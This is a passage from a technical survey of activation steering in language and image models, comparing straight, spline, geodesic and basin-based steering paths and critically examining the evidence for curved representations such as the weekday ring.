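The spline requires a label for every prompt and a known order for the labels. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, try to do without both, though their method still needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays. They train a small network, the encoder, to convert activations into vectors with fewer dimensions, whose distances match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. They then use the encoder's pullback metric as a substitute for the output pullback because it takes less compute.

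They used the same four tasks and layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with about 1,000 prompts per task. For each pair of centroids, they started from a chain of points and adjusted it to shorten its length under the learned metric. The results were mixed:

| Measure | Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural outputs | Straight | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
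| | Spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| | Learned metric | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Target probability at the end | Straight or spline | 4.9% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| | Learned metric | 20.2% | 46.7% | 7.4% | 78.5% |
| Intermediate answers visited | Spline | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
| | Learned metric | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

The learned path gave the target a higher probability on all four tasks. It was more natural on the two tasks with few possible answers and less natural on the other two.

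The higher target probability comes from how Oozeer and colleagues insert the points, not from the metric, which affects only the route. All three paths end at the same target centroid. For the learned path, they replace the whole activation. For the other two, they replace only the part inside the 64 PCA dimensions and keep the rest of the original activation, which still carries information about the original question. They say this matches the software of Wurgaft and colleagues, whose paper nevertheless describes the edit as replacing the activation.

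The same difference could explain some of the improvement in naturalness. Testing a straight path with full replacement would show whether it does, and Oozeer and colleagues list this comparison as future work. When they trained encoders on the 64 dimensions instead, none of the 22 versions they tried steered the model better than a straight line.

For weekdays, they also calculated the true output pullback, which takes about three minutes per path instead of 30 seconds. The resulting paths differed from the encoder's by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, and every score was the same, so they conclude that the encoder is a faithful substitute. But the paths would agree just as closely if both optimisations had hardly moved from a common starting path, so it matters how far both paths depart from a straight line.

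They also did not reproduce the spline's advantage. On weekdays, the spline path was no more natural than the straight path, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found it better by a factor of 2.7. Along both paths, the most probable token was a weekday at only 4% to 5% of the points. Even full replacement with the target centroid gave the right day an average probability of only 20%. The natural outputs in this set-up thus seem to put much of their probability on tokens other than weekdays, so a small distance from them is weak evidence of successful steering.

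### Why an output pullback permits unnatural activations

A VAE decoder turns a short latent vector into a large image, and its pullback metric measures movement among the images it can produce. In the weekday task, a language model instead maps an activation with 4,096 entries to only eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The probabilities add up to 1, so only seven can vary independently.

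At least 4,089 of the 4,096 dimensions are therefore free, in the sense that a small step v in one of them leaves all eight probabilities unchanged. Then Jv = 0, and the length of the step under the output pullback is

√(vᵀJᵀgJv + ε‖v‖²) = √ε · ‖v‖.

If ε is 0.0001, a step of length 1 costs 0.01, whether or not it leads away from natural activations.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the output depends only on x and natural activations (x, y) lie on the parabola y = x². One path from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) follows the parabola, and another follows the straight line y = 1. Both take x from −1 to 1, so they have the same length in outputs. The ε term then favours the straight line because it is shorter in activation space, although its midpoint (0, 1) is well away from the parabola.

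In their glossary, Oozeer and colleagues state the opposite, that steps off the manifold are long. But they also explain that the encoder strongly compresses off-manifold directions, and compression makes steps short under a pullback metric. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by defining the output map only for naturally occurring activations. Restricting their search to 32 dimensions has a similar effect in practice.

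Free directions don't change the next token's probabilities, so moving along them is harmless if only the next token matters. But later layers also use the activation to compute what attention passes on to later positions. Two activations with the same next-token probabilities can therefore lead to different text a few words later, and a metric based only on those probabilities doesn't measure that difference.

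The output pullback also gives no advantage to paths through intermediate answers. In square-root coordinates, all distributions lie on a sphere, and "certainly Tuesday" is at right angles to "certainly Friday". The shortest route between them is a quarter circle that blends the two directly. Going through "certainly Wednesday" and "certainly Thursday" is three times as long. The detour can be short only if the outputs for neighbouring days overlap a good deal.

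Oozeer and colleagues leave open why the learned metric did worse on larger sets of answers. With 91 ages, most pairs of outputs hardly overlap, so their Hellinger distances are all close to the maximum. The encoder then learns little about which ages lie between 36 and 91, which may explain the worse results. Its path visited only 14% of the intermediate ages, and the naturalness score penalises skipping ages when the model blends distant ages along the way.

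### Ordered attributes in image models

Image generators allow a cleaner test of intermediate states because people can prompt for them. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) steer the activations inside FLUX.1, a text-to-image model built from transformer blocks. They prompt for straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, using the same starting noise each time. The activations for the middle three prompts show where the intermediate states lie.

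The intermediate states lie well off the straight line between the endpoints. Across the concepts tested, more than 0.4 of the step to an intermediate state, and typically more than 0.7, is at right angles to that line. Butt and colleagues take this to mean that at most 30% of the step lies along the line. That figure is too low if the measure is a ratio of lengths, as its name implies, because by Pythagoras a step with 0.7 of its length at right angles to the line still has 0.71 of its length along it.

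Their method, KANSteer, trains a network that assigns each activation a single number, its position along the concept, and a second network that turns positions into points on a curve. Steering with strength α adds the difference between two points on the curve:

x → x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)),

where e(x) is the position of x and γ is the curve. If the curve is straight, this reduces to adding a fixed vector. On a bent curve, the step depends on where the activation starts.

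Steering along a straight line tended to leave hair straight over a range of strengths and then turn it curly all at once. The prompted activations confirm that the path should bend. The sudden change alone wouldn't prove this, since Bigelow and colleagues showed that a flat representation can produce one too. The curve lowered FID from 47.9 to 28.6 in the one-step version of FLUX.1, with images from direct prompts as the reference. It also did better in a four-step version and in a much slower one, without any retraining.

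Butt and colleagues also fitted both methods to the first three attributes and then steered to the last two. FID was 61.7 for the curve and 89.1 for the line. This partly answers the objection to the weekday score, because the curve had to reach states that weren't used to fit it. It reached them imperfectly, and even when fitted to all five attributes, it left 47% of the change in activations unexplained, compared with 62% for the line.

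The straight method adds the same vector to every activation, while the curved method adapts its step to each one, so some of the curved method's improvement may come from this adaptation rather than from the curvature. Researchers could run the same kind of check on language models by prompting for slightly, moderately and extremely flattering answers and recording where the activations fall.

### Behavioural traits

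Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, apply a curved method to traits that have no obvious order, such as power-seeking and rudeness. They use kernel PCA with polynomials of degree 2 or 3. With degree 2, this amounts to listing all the entries of an activation together with their squares and pairwise products, and then running ordinary PCA on the longer list. The method has four steps:

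1. Convert the current activation into kernel PCA coordinates.
2. Add a multiple of the difference of means, computed in those coordinates.
3. Convert the result back into an activation. No exact inverse exists, so they estimate one from the training data.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the coordinates failed to capture.

A straight step in the new coordinates becomes a curved one in activation space, and its size and direction vary between activations. The table compares this curved step with an ordinary difference-of-means vector in two small models. The first four rows show the increase in the probability of the matching answer to a multiple-choice question, in percentage points. The other rows show the increase in a language model's rating of free-form answers, out of 100.

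| Trait | Phi-3.5 mini, straight | Phi-3.5 mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
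| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight with free-form answers, where it did much worse on Llama for humour and rudeness. The free-form ratings measure only the trait, not whether the text remained coherent.

The multiple-choice results for Phi need caution. Straight steering moved the multiple-choice probabilities by less than 3 points but raised the free-form ratings by 61 to 90 points, so the layer or range of strengths may have been unsuitable for the multiple-choice vectors.

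Raval and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data on spheres of different sizes. On small, sharply curved spheres, the curved method deviated from the data about a third as much as the straight method. In this test, though, step 3 returned a weighted average of training points, which can't leave the region those points span at any steering strength, while a straight step can go arbitrarily far. The curved method's advantage at high strengths therefore comes partly from this built-in limit on step size.

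### A distortion ratio that doesn't measure curvature

To show that activation space is curved, Raval and colleagues train VAEs on activations. For 500 random pairs of activations, they divide the geodesic distance under the decoder's pullback metric by the straight-line distance between the latent vectors. They take a ratio near 1 to mean the space is flat and a ratio far above 1 as evidence against linear steering.

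The geodesic distance measures movement among activations, while the straight-line distance measures movement in the VAE's latent space, so their ratio can differ from 1 even when nothing is curved. For example, the decoder f(z) = 2z has the pullback metric JᵀJ = 4I, so the geodesic between z₁ and z₂ is a straight line of length 2‖z₁ − z₂‖, and the ratio is 2 for every pair. With f(z) = z/2, the ratio would be 0.5.

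Variation in the ratio isn't evidence of curvature either. With the flat decoder f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 3z₂), the ratio ranges from 1 to 3 depending on the direction between the two points. Raval and colleagues' appendix defines both distances in the same way and gives no normalisation that would remove the problem. Since a VAE's prior pushes latent vectors towards a standard spread whatever the size of the activations, a high ratio may just mean the activations vary a lot. Differences in the ratio between concepts could have the same cause.

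Dividing the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations would put both distances in the same units. That ratio is 1 for any linear decoder and rises only if the path has to bend to follow the surface. The published ratios don't establish how curved the activations for these traits are.

### Personas in longer dialogues

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) study longer texts, using about 2,000 personas and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each persona is a short description in the system prompt, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict. For each persona, they record the activation at the end of each of the model's answers to 40 questions, average these activations, and subtract the average without a persona.

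They link each persona to its nearest neighbours in a network. A link has more weight if it runs in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ. They find the route between two personas with the lowest total weight, smooth it with a spline, and use the result as the geodesic. The route's total weight predicted how similarly two personas would behave better than straight-line distance did. In Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly identified the more similar of two personas 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance.

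To test steering, they placed ten points along each path and generated at least 20 turns of dialogue at every point. The table shows results in Llama for the 50 pairs whose geodesic differed most from a straight line:

| Path | Coherence | Smoothness | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Slerp | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Network route without smoothing | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
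| Geodesic | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Slerp did little better than the straight line, so having the right length or pace can't explain much of the gain. The unsmoothed route, which jumps from one known persona to the next, had most of the geodesic's advantage in coherence. The method seems to benefit mainly from staying near vectors that correspond to a working persona.

The three measures are not equally convincing. Adherence is the distance to the nearest known persona, measured with the same network that produced the geodesic. Coherence is how similar the responses are to one another, so a model that kept repeating itself would score well. Smoothness, the share of personality scores that move towards the target at each step, doesn't depend on the network. The best evidence comes from three human raters, who gave geodesic dialogues an average of 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and straight ones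 3.41.

For pairs whose geodesic was nearly straight, the methods performed about equally. Xu and colleagues recommend geodesic steering when the geodesic's length is more than 1.2 times the straight-line distance. This ratio also mixes units, because the geodesic's length is measured relative to the local spread of personas, while the straight-line distance is in raw activation units. Doubling every activation would roughly halve the ratio, so the threshold may not suit another model.

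The path also describes only the vector that Xu and colleagues add to the current activation. Even if that vector stays close to those of known personas, the resulting activation may not be natural.

The study compares seven kinds of steering path with each other but not with prompting. Every vector in it comes from a persona that the model adopted in response to a system prompt describing it. A prompt describing a mixture of two personas would be a simple alternative to steering, and prompting outperformed most forms of steering in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

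## Empty regions between known points

Curved steering worked best when its path ran close to known states, such as the centroid for Wednesday or the vector of a working persona. Most of a smooth curve lies between such points, and even a curve that fits them well may pass through states that the network can't process sensibly. Image researchers met this problem early, because some pairs of images have no realistic intermediates.

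### Gaps between classes of image

The dead zones that White warned of arise because a latent space often has more dimensions than the data need. A vector in a dead zone can have an ordinary length, so slerp can pass through one. To work around this, White encoded about 30,000 images that the model hadn't trained on and interpolated only over the short distances between nearest neighbours.

With some data, a GAN can't avoid such gaps. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) gives the example of two classes of photographs, badgers and zebras. A generator is a continuous function, so a small enough step in latent space changes the picture only slightly. Any path from a badger to a zebra must therefore pass through pictures that are neither.

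Suppose a generator has to turn a number z, drawn from N(0, 1), into −1 (badger) half the time and +1 (zebra) the other half. It can output −1 when z is below −0.05 and +1 when z is above 0.05, and rise steeply in between. Only 4% of draws land on the slope, where the output is neither animal, but every continuous path from one side to the other crosses it. A steeper slope makes such draws rarer, but a path from badger to zebra still has to cross it.

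Rapid change in the generator's output is therefore a sign of a gap. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) filters out samples where the output changes fast, as measured by the Frobenius norm of the generator's Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

Slerp and geodesics can't avoid the gap, because they too start at a badger and end at a zebra. They only determine where the path crosses it. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) trains several generators, each of which can cover a separate class, but this leaves no path between classes. Some classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, do shade into each other.

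The later layers of a transformer are also continuous, so a path between its activations for Tuesday and Friday must produce intermediate outputs. But those outputs are probabilities, and an even split between two days is a valid prediction, unlike an image of half a zebra, which doesn't show a valid animal. A transformer also has no connected prior that its activations must fill. The activations come from separate texts, and training doesn't require anything to lie between them.

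### Holes in text autoencoders

Words are discrete, so text has no natural smooth transitions. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained networks to compress a sentence into a vector and then reconstruct it. With a plain autoencoder, the straight path from "i went to the store to buy some groceries" to "horses are my favorite animal" passed through "horses are to buy any groceries". With a variational autoencoder (VAE), every sentence was grammatical on the two paths they printed as main examples. One path went from "he was silent for a long moment" through "it was dark and cold" to "it was my turn". Bowman and colleagues attribute this to the VAE representing each sentence as a region of latent vectors instead of a single point, so that the regions fill the space.

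Text decoded from a midpoint between two latent vectors is grammatical partly because the decoder is itself a language model. It predicts each word from the previous words as well as from the latent vector, and in most early training runs it learned to ignore the latent vector. When Bowman and colleagues hid all the previous words from the decoder, its samples stopped being plausible English ("i i hear some of of of"). Grammatical text from a midpoint therefore doesn't prove that the midpoint means anything, just as fluent text from a steered language model doesn't prove that the steered activation does.

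In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) tried something closer to steering. They trained a VAE on restaurant reviews, found one latent entry that predicted a review's sentiment with about 75% accuracy, and changed that entry to reverse the sentiment. In the table, BLEU measures how much of the original wording survives, on a scale from 0 to 100.

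| Change | Reviews with the new sentiment | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 26.8% | 27.9 |
| Two standard deviations | 57.5% | 11.7 |
| To the most extreme training value | 88.1% | 4.6 |
| Their own method | 60.2% | 33.7 |

After the largest change to an entry in its latent vector, a complaint about a pizza without toppings became a review that praised the service and said "the food is top notch in charlotte". The density of encoded training reviews around the new vector fell as the entry moved further. Linking nearby encodings into a graph produced one connected piece for a VAE trained on images but many separate pieces for the text VAE.

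The paper's method confines part of the latent vector to a triangle and adds a training term that spreads the reviews across it. Without that term, edits changed the sentiment of only 12.3% of reviews. This is better evidence than the correlation with density because it shows that filling the space makes the edits work.

*On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (Li, Peng and Lin, 2021) defines a hole differently, as a place where a small step in latent space causes an unusually large change in the output. Holes of this kind are common. In one VAE, a search along 85 short lines found over 200 of them in a region about 0.1 wide, in a latent space more than 5 wide. But they are not empty. For a basic VAE trained on Yelp reviews, text decoded from holes had an average perplexity of 428, compared with 386 for points right next to them and 18,241 for the same coordinates in an untrained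 VAE. Many of these holes may just be boundaries where the decoded text changes from one sentence to another.

A region can be empty because few training vectors lie there, or look like a hole because the output changes quickly across it. These don't always occur together. The hole in Hauberg's ring contained no data, but a smooth decoder's output changed slowly across it.

### Looking for points between the weekdays

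Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, checked for both kinds of gap on the weekday curve. Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they drew a closed spline through the seven centroids, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 140 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the activation at the weekday in layer 2, and measured the effect at the full stop. The steered activation was

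h + σ(u) − c,

where σ(u) is a point on the spline and c is the centroid of the day in the sentence. Unlike the overwriting described by Wurgaft and colleagues, this keeps the offset of h from its centroid.

Moving around the curve at an even pace changed the output in steps, with hardly any change near each weekday and quick changes in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. The contrast between the weekdays and the gaps between them grew from layer to layer after the edit, so it doesn't arise only when the model converts its last activation into words.

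They also computed the Jacobian of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation, at points on the curve, inside it and outside it. Its Frobenius norm, the measure that reveals gaps in GANs, had seven minima, one at each weekday. These low-sensitivity regions stretch towards the centre and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between the days than at them:

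| Direction of a small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, unrelated to the weekdays | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large ratios in the first row are weak evidence of a gap, because any representation that switches from one day to the next is most sensitive at the switch. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts such a switch even for a flat representation. A switch is a less natural explanation for extra sensitivity in unrelated directions, but that extra sensitivity is only 9% in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL.

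Gupta and colleagues tested whether the steps appear only because there are seven weekday words. When they removed 14 weekday tokens from the output, the changes became smaller but still had seven peaks. The tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays.

The steps also appeared with the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues when the edit was applied at the weekday in the question. At the position where the answer will appear, layer 2 carries no usable information about the day, and steering there fails until about layer 18. The early experiments therefore change the day the model has just processed, while the late ones change an answer it has almost finished computing. Activations near the output translate almost directly into log-probabilities, so a smooth response there is little evidence about whether the earlier representation is continuous.

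### Time of day, uncertainty and ordinary text

If the arcs between weekdays are meaningful, some text should produce activations on them. Text that mentions the time of day is an obvious candidate, and an earlier study found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday's representation slightly towards the day before.

Gupta and colleagues used sentences that gave a clock time and a day. Each of the seven days takes up about 51° of a circle, so midnight would be about 26° from noon if the angle encoded time. The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. The shifts went in the expected direction, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

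They then tested whether the small shift has any effect. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same length in the direction that separates early from late times, with the component along the curve removed, changed the prediction by 1.1 hours one way and 1.8 hours the other. So the model represents the time of day in a different direction.

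The second candidate was uncertainty. The prompts named two days with varying confidence, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and the experimenters recorded the activation at the full stop. As the two days became equally likely, activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke rather than around the circle. For days two apart, the distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the curve's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the prompt favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of activations were on that day's spoke. Five other wordings gave similar results, though the spokes of neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly.

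In these prompts, the activations for an even split between two days mostly didn't lie between the two days, yet the naturalness score of Wurgaft and colleagues counts an even blend of neighbouring days as natural.

The last test used 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. The activations for a single weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the curve's radius, and neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart, so the activations seemed to fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and revealed seven separate clusters. The preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together, without rotating them.

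This last test was unlikely to find a continuous ring because it reads the activation at a weekday name, and there are only seven of those. Text that implies a time without naming its day, such as a description of the small hours after a Tuesday party, would be more likely to produce intermediate states. The uncertainty prompts come closer to this, since both days appear before the full stop. In web text, however, the day is hard to recover from any position after the weekday name, so the model may not keep this information at the full stop.

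### Consequences for steering along curves

These results are evidence against the idea that every point on the weekday curve represents a moment in the week. They also weaken the argument that smooth behaviour at layer 28 shows a continuous representation.

Empty regions between the known points are compatible with the circular order of the days, and with the finding that a spline leads through Wednesday and Thursday on the way to Friday while a straight line tends to skip them. A spline can do this even if only its seven known points are meaningful. In that case its benefit comes from passing through those points, and jumping from centroid to centroid would work about as well. The persona experiments are consistent with this, since the unsmoothed route through known personas had most of the geodesic's advantage in coherence.

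The web-text result is encouraging for ordinary steering because it suggests that the activations for one weekday are roughly a shifted copy of those for another. If so, the step from Tuesday to Friday is nearly the same in every sentence, and taking that full step in a straight line from a Tuesday activation should end close to the Friday cluster.

Weekdays may also be a special case because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work, and their tests don't cover the inferred average of a list of numbers or the position of a car on a hill. They acknowledge that the high sensitivity between days could come from the spline, and that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations.

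### Plateaus and basins

The spokes are an example of activation plateaus, which are regions where a small displacement has little effect on the output. The output changes quickly at the edge of a plateau.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped such regions in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They take an activation x and a direction u at right angles to it, both scaled to length 1, and trace the circle

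γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (cos θ · x + sin θ · u).

Every point on the circle has the same length as the original activation. The method passes these points through one or more layers and measures how fast the output moves as the angle θ changes. Where the output moves slowly, the layers squeeze neighbouring points together, and such a region is called a basin.

Natural activations lie in basins. On a circle through two natural activations, the output changes quickly somewhere between them, which means the layers push the two apart. When Finlayson and colleagues drew artificial activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, pairs of them usually shared a basin. The height of the barrier between two activations separated natural pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly, with scores between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

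Matching the mean and covariance is therefore not enough to make activations natural, yet this Gaussian would get a perfect score on the Fréchet distance, which Luo and colleagues used to judge their diffusion model.

As the artificial activations passed through more layers, they came to grow in length much as natural ones do. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move unusual activations back towards the natural region. If they are right, a steered activation can leave that region at one layer and return close to it several layers later.

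Some absorption happens without any correction, because activations grow with depth and a fixed displacement becomes smaller relative to them. Token selection can hide the remaining effect. If a displacement lowers the top token's probability from 60% to 55% and raises the runner-up's from 30% to 35%, a model that always picks the most probable token still writes the same word. An image decoder has no such selection step, so a small latent displacement changes the pixels at least slightly.

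Basins also suggest how far to steer. Finlayson and colleagues moved English activations in Llama towards Chinese, using the difference between the average activations of Wikipedia articles in the two languages. Each language had its own basin, and their method sets the steering strength separately for each activation so that the activation lands at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese or clearly non-Chinese. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

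| Strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, non-Chinese | Other web text, Chinese | Other web text, non-Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Bottom of the basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from tuning a single strength. Aiming for the basin adds a little more, especially on text unlike the tuning text, but the gap to the best possible strength remains wide on Wikipedia. The test also covers only the next token, so it doesn't show whether longer text stays coherent. Many of the maps come from activations whose preceding text the experimenters had removed, though the length profiles were similar with that text in place.

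### Activations that no prompt can produce

A stricter standard of naturalness is whether any text produces a given activation. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no text produces a steered activation.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts. Each produces one activation at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points with no volume, so adding a random vector to one has zero probability of landing exactly on another.

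A difference of means isn't random, because it depends on the same weights as the activations themselves. For this case the proof treats the weights, Θ, as the random quantity:

1. For two prompts s and s′, let r(s) and r(s′) be their activations and v the steering vector. Define g(Θ) = ‖r(s′) − r(s) − v‖², which is zero only if steering s gives the activation of s′.
2. The function g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
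3. Find one choice of weights for which g is not zero. This rules out the first possibility.
4. Randomly initialised weights therefore almost surely give no match. An earlier result, on which the proof relies, extends this to weights after a finite number of training steps.

The proof requires at least two prompts in each group. With one prompt in each, the vector is r(x) − r(y), and adding it to r(y) gives exactly r(x). Even a vector designed to create such a match at one position almost surely fails to create one at the next.

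An activation can be harmless even if no prompt produces it. The theorem holds regardless of the displacement's size, so adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation also gives a result that no prompt produces. The next-token probabilities would still be practically the same, because the later layers are continuous. The centroids for Tuesday and Friday almost surely match no prompt either. An ordinary activation also matches no prompt after a computer rounds its entries, because the proof assumes exact real numbers.

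In image generators with a Gaussian prior, by contrast, every latent vector is reachable in principle, because the prior gives each one some density. Yet Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to make a realistic picture from the origin. Whether a vector is reachable is therefore a poor guide to output quality in both kinds of model.

It would be more useful to know how close a steered activation is to the nearest natural one, but Mishra and colleagues leave that question for future work. Counting the possible prompts isn't enough to answer it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1250 prompts of 250 tokens, more than the 10^1233 corners of a cube in 4,096 dimensions, but the activations those prompts produce could be densely packed in some regions and absent from others.

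Their experiments give some indication of how far steered activations lie from those any prompt produces. They used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position in turn. The algorithm recovered prompts exactly from unsteered activations. For steered activations, no token came close to matching, even at the first position. When forced to pick the nearest token at each position, the algorithm mostly returned the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. The steering vector had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them near those of another.

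The search considers only prompts of the same length, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour in front of a prompt. Adding examples moved the activations farther from the steered ones, even when the behaviour became similar. Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which examples and steering add to the same log odds, may still describe the behaviour correctly, because two different activations can produce the same answer.

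### Harmless and harmful departures

The argument for curved paths assumes that leaving the natural region damages the output. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. They examine interventions used to study how a network works, including adding a difference of means. Three common methods moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

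The simplest harmless case is a displacement that the next step ignores. If that step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

However long v is, it has no effect on the result. The same idea applies to all the remaining layers together if adding v never changes the output.

To show how a departure can do harm, Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network that sorts activations with four entries into classes A and B. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network has three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

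- u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- u₂ = h₂ − 0.5
- u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The classifier outputs A if the total is positive. The first member of class A activates only u₁, and the second activates only u₂. Class B activates nothing, and no natural input activates u₃.

The difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first member of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now chooses A, as intended, but only because u₃ equals 0.5, and the network never uses that pathway in normal operation. For the second member of class B, the same vector works through u₁, as a natural input would.

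Grant and colleagues report that moving the steered activation to the nearest point on the line between the two members of class A removes the effect, and they take this as confirmation that the effect depended on leaving the natural region. But that nearest point is the average of class A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the network doesn't classify the input as class A. Moving the second steered activation to the line gives the same point and also removes the effect, although that activation had used a natural pathway. In this network, then, correcting an activation towards known examples moves it into an empty region between them.

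A hidden pathway can also cause damage that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context can switch the answer to a third class, C. This happens with the steered activation once the signal exceeds 0.75, but with natural activations only once it exceeds 1.25. An experiment that used only signals below 0.75 would miss the difference. Steering could likewise pass a test on one kind of prompt and fail on another, which is a reason to test it on varied prompts.

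Keeping altered vectors close to natural ones seems to help. In an artificial classification task, Grant and colleagues trained their intervention to land near the average of natural vectors with the intended properties. The distance between the altered and natural distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Interventions with smaller departures from the natural distribution also transferred better to new classes. But the method reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway.

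A hidden pathway matters to someone who wants to explain the model, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour, as long as the change holds up across contexts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that, for a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.
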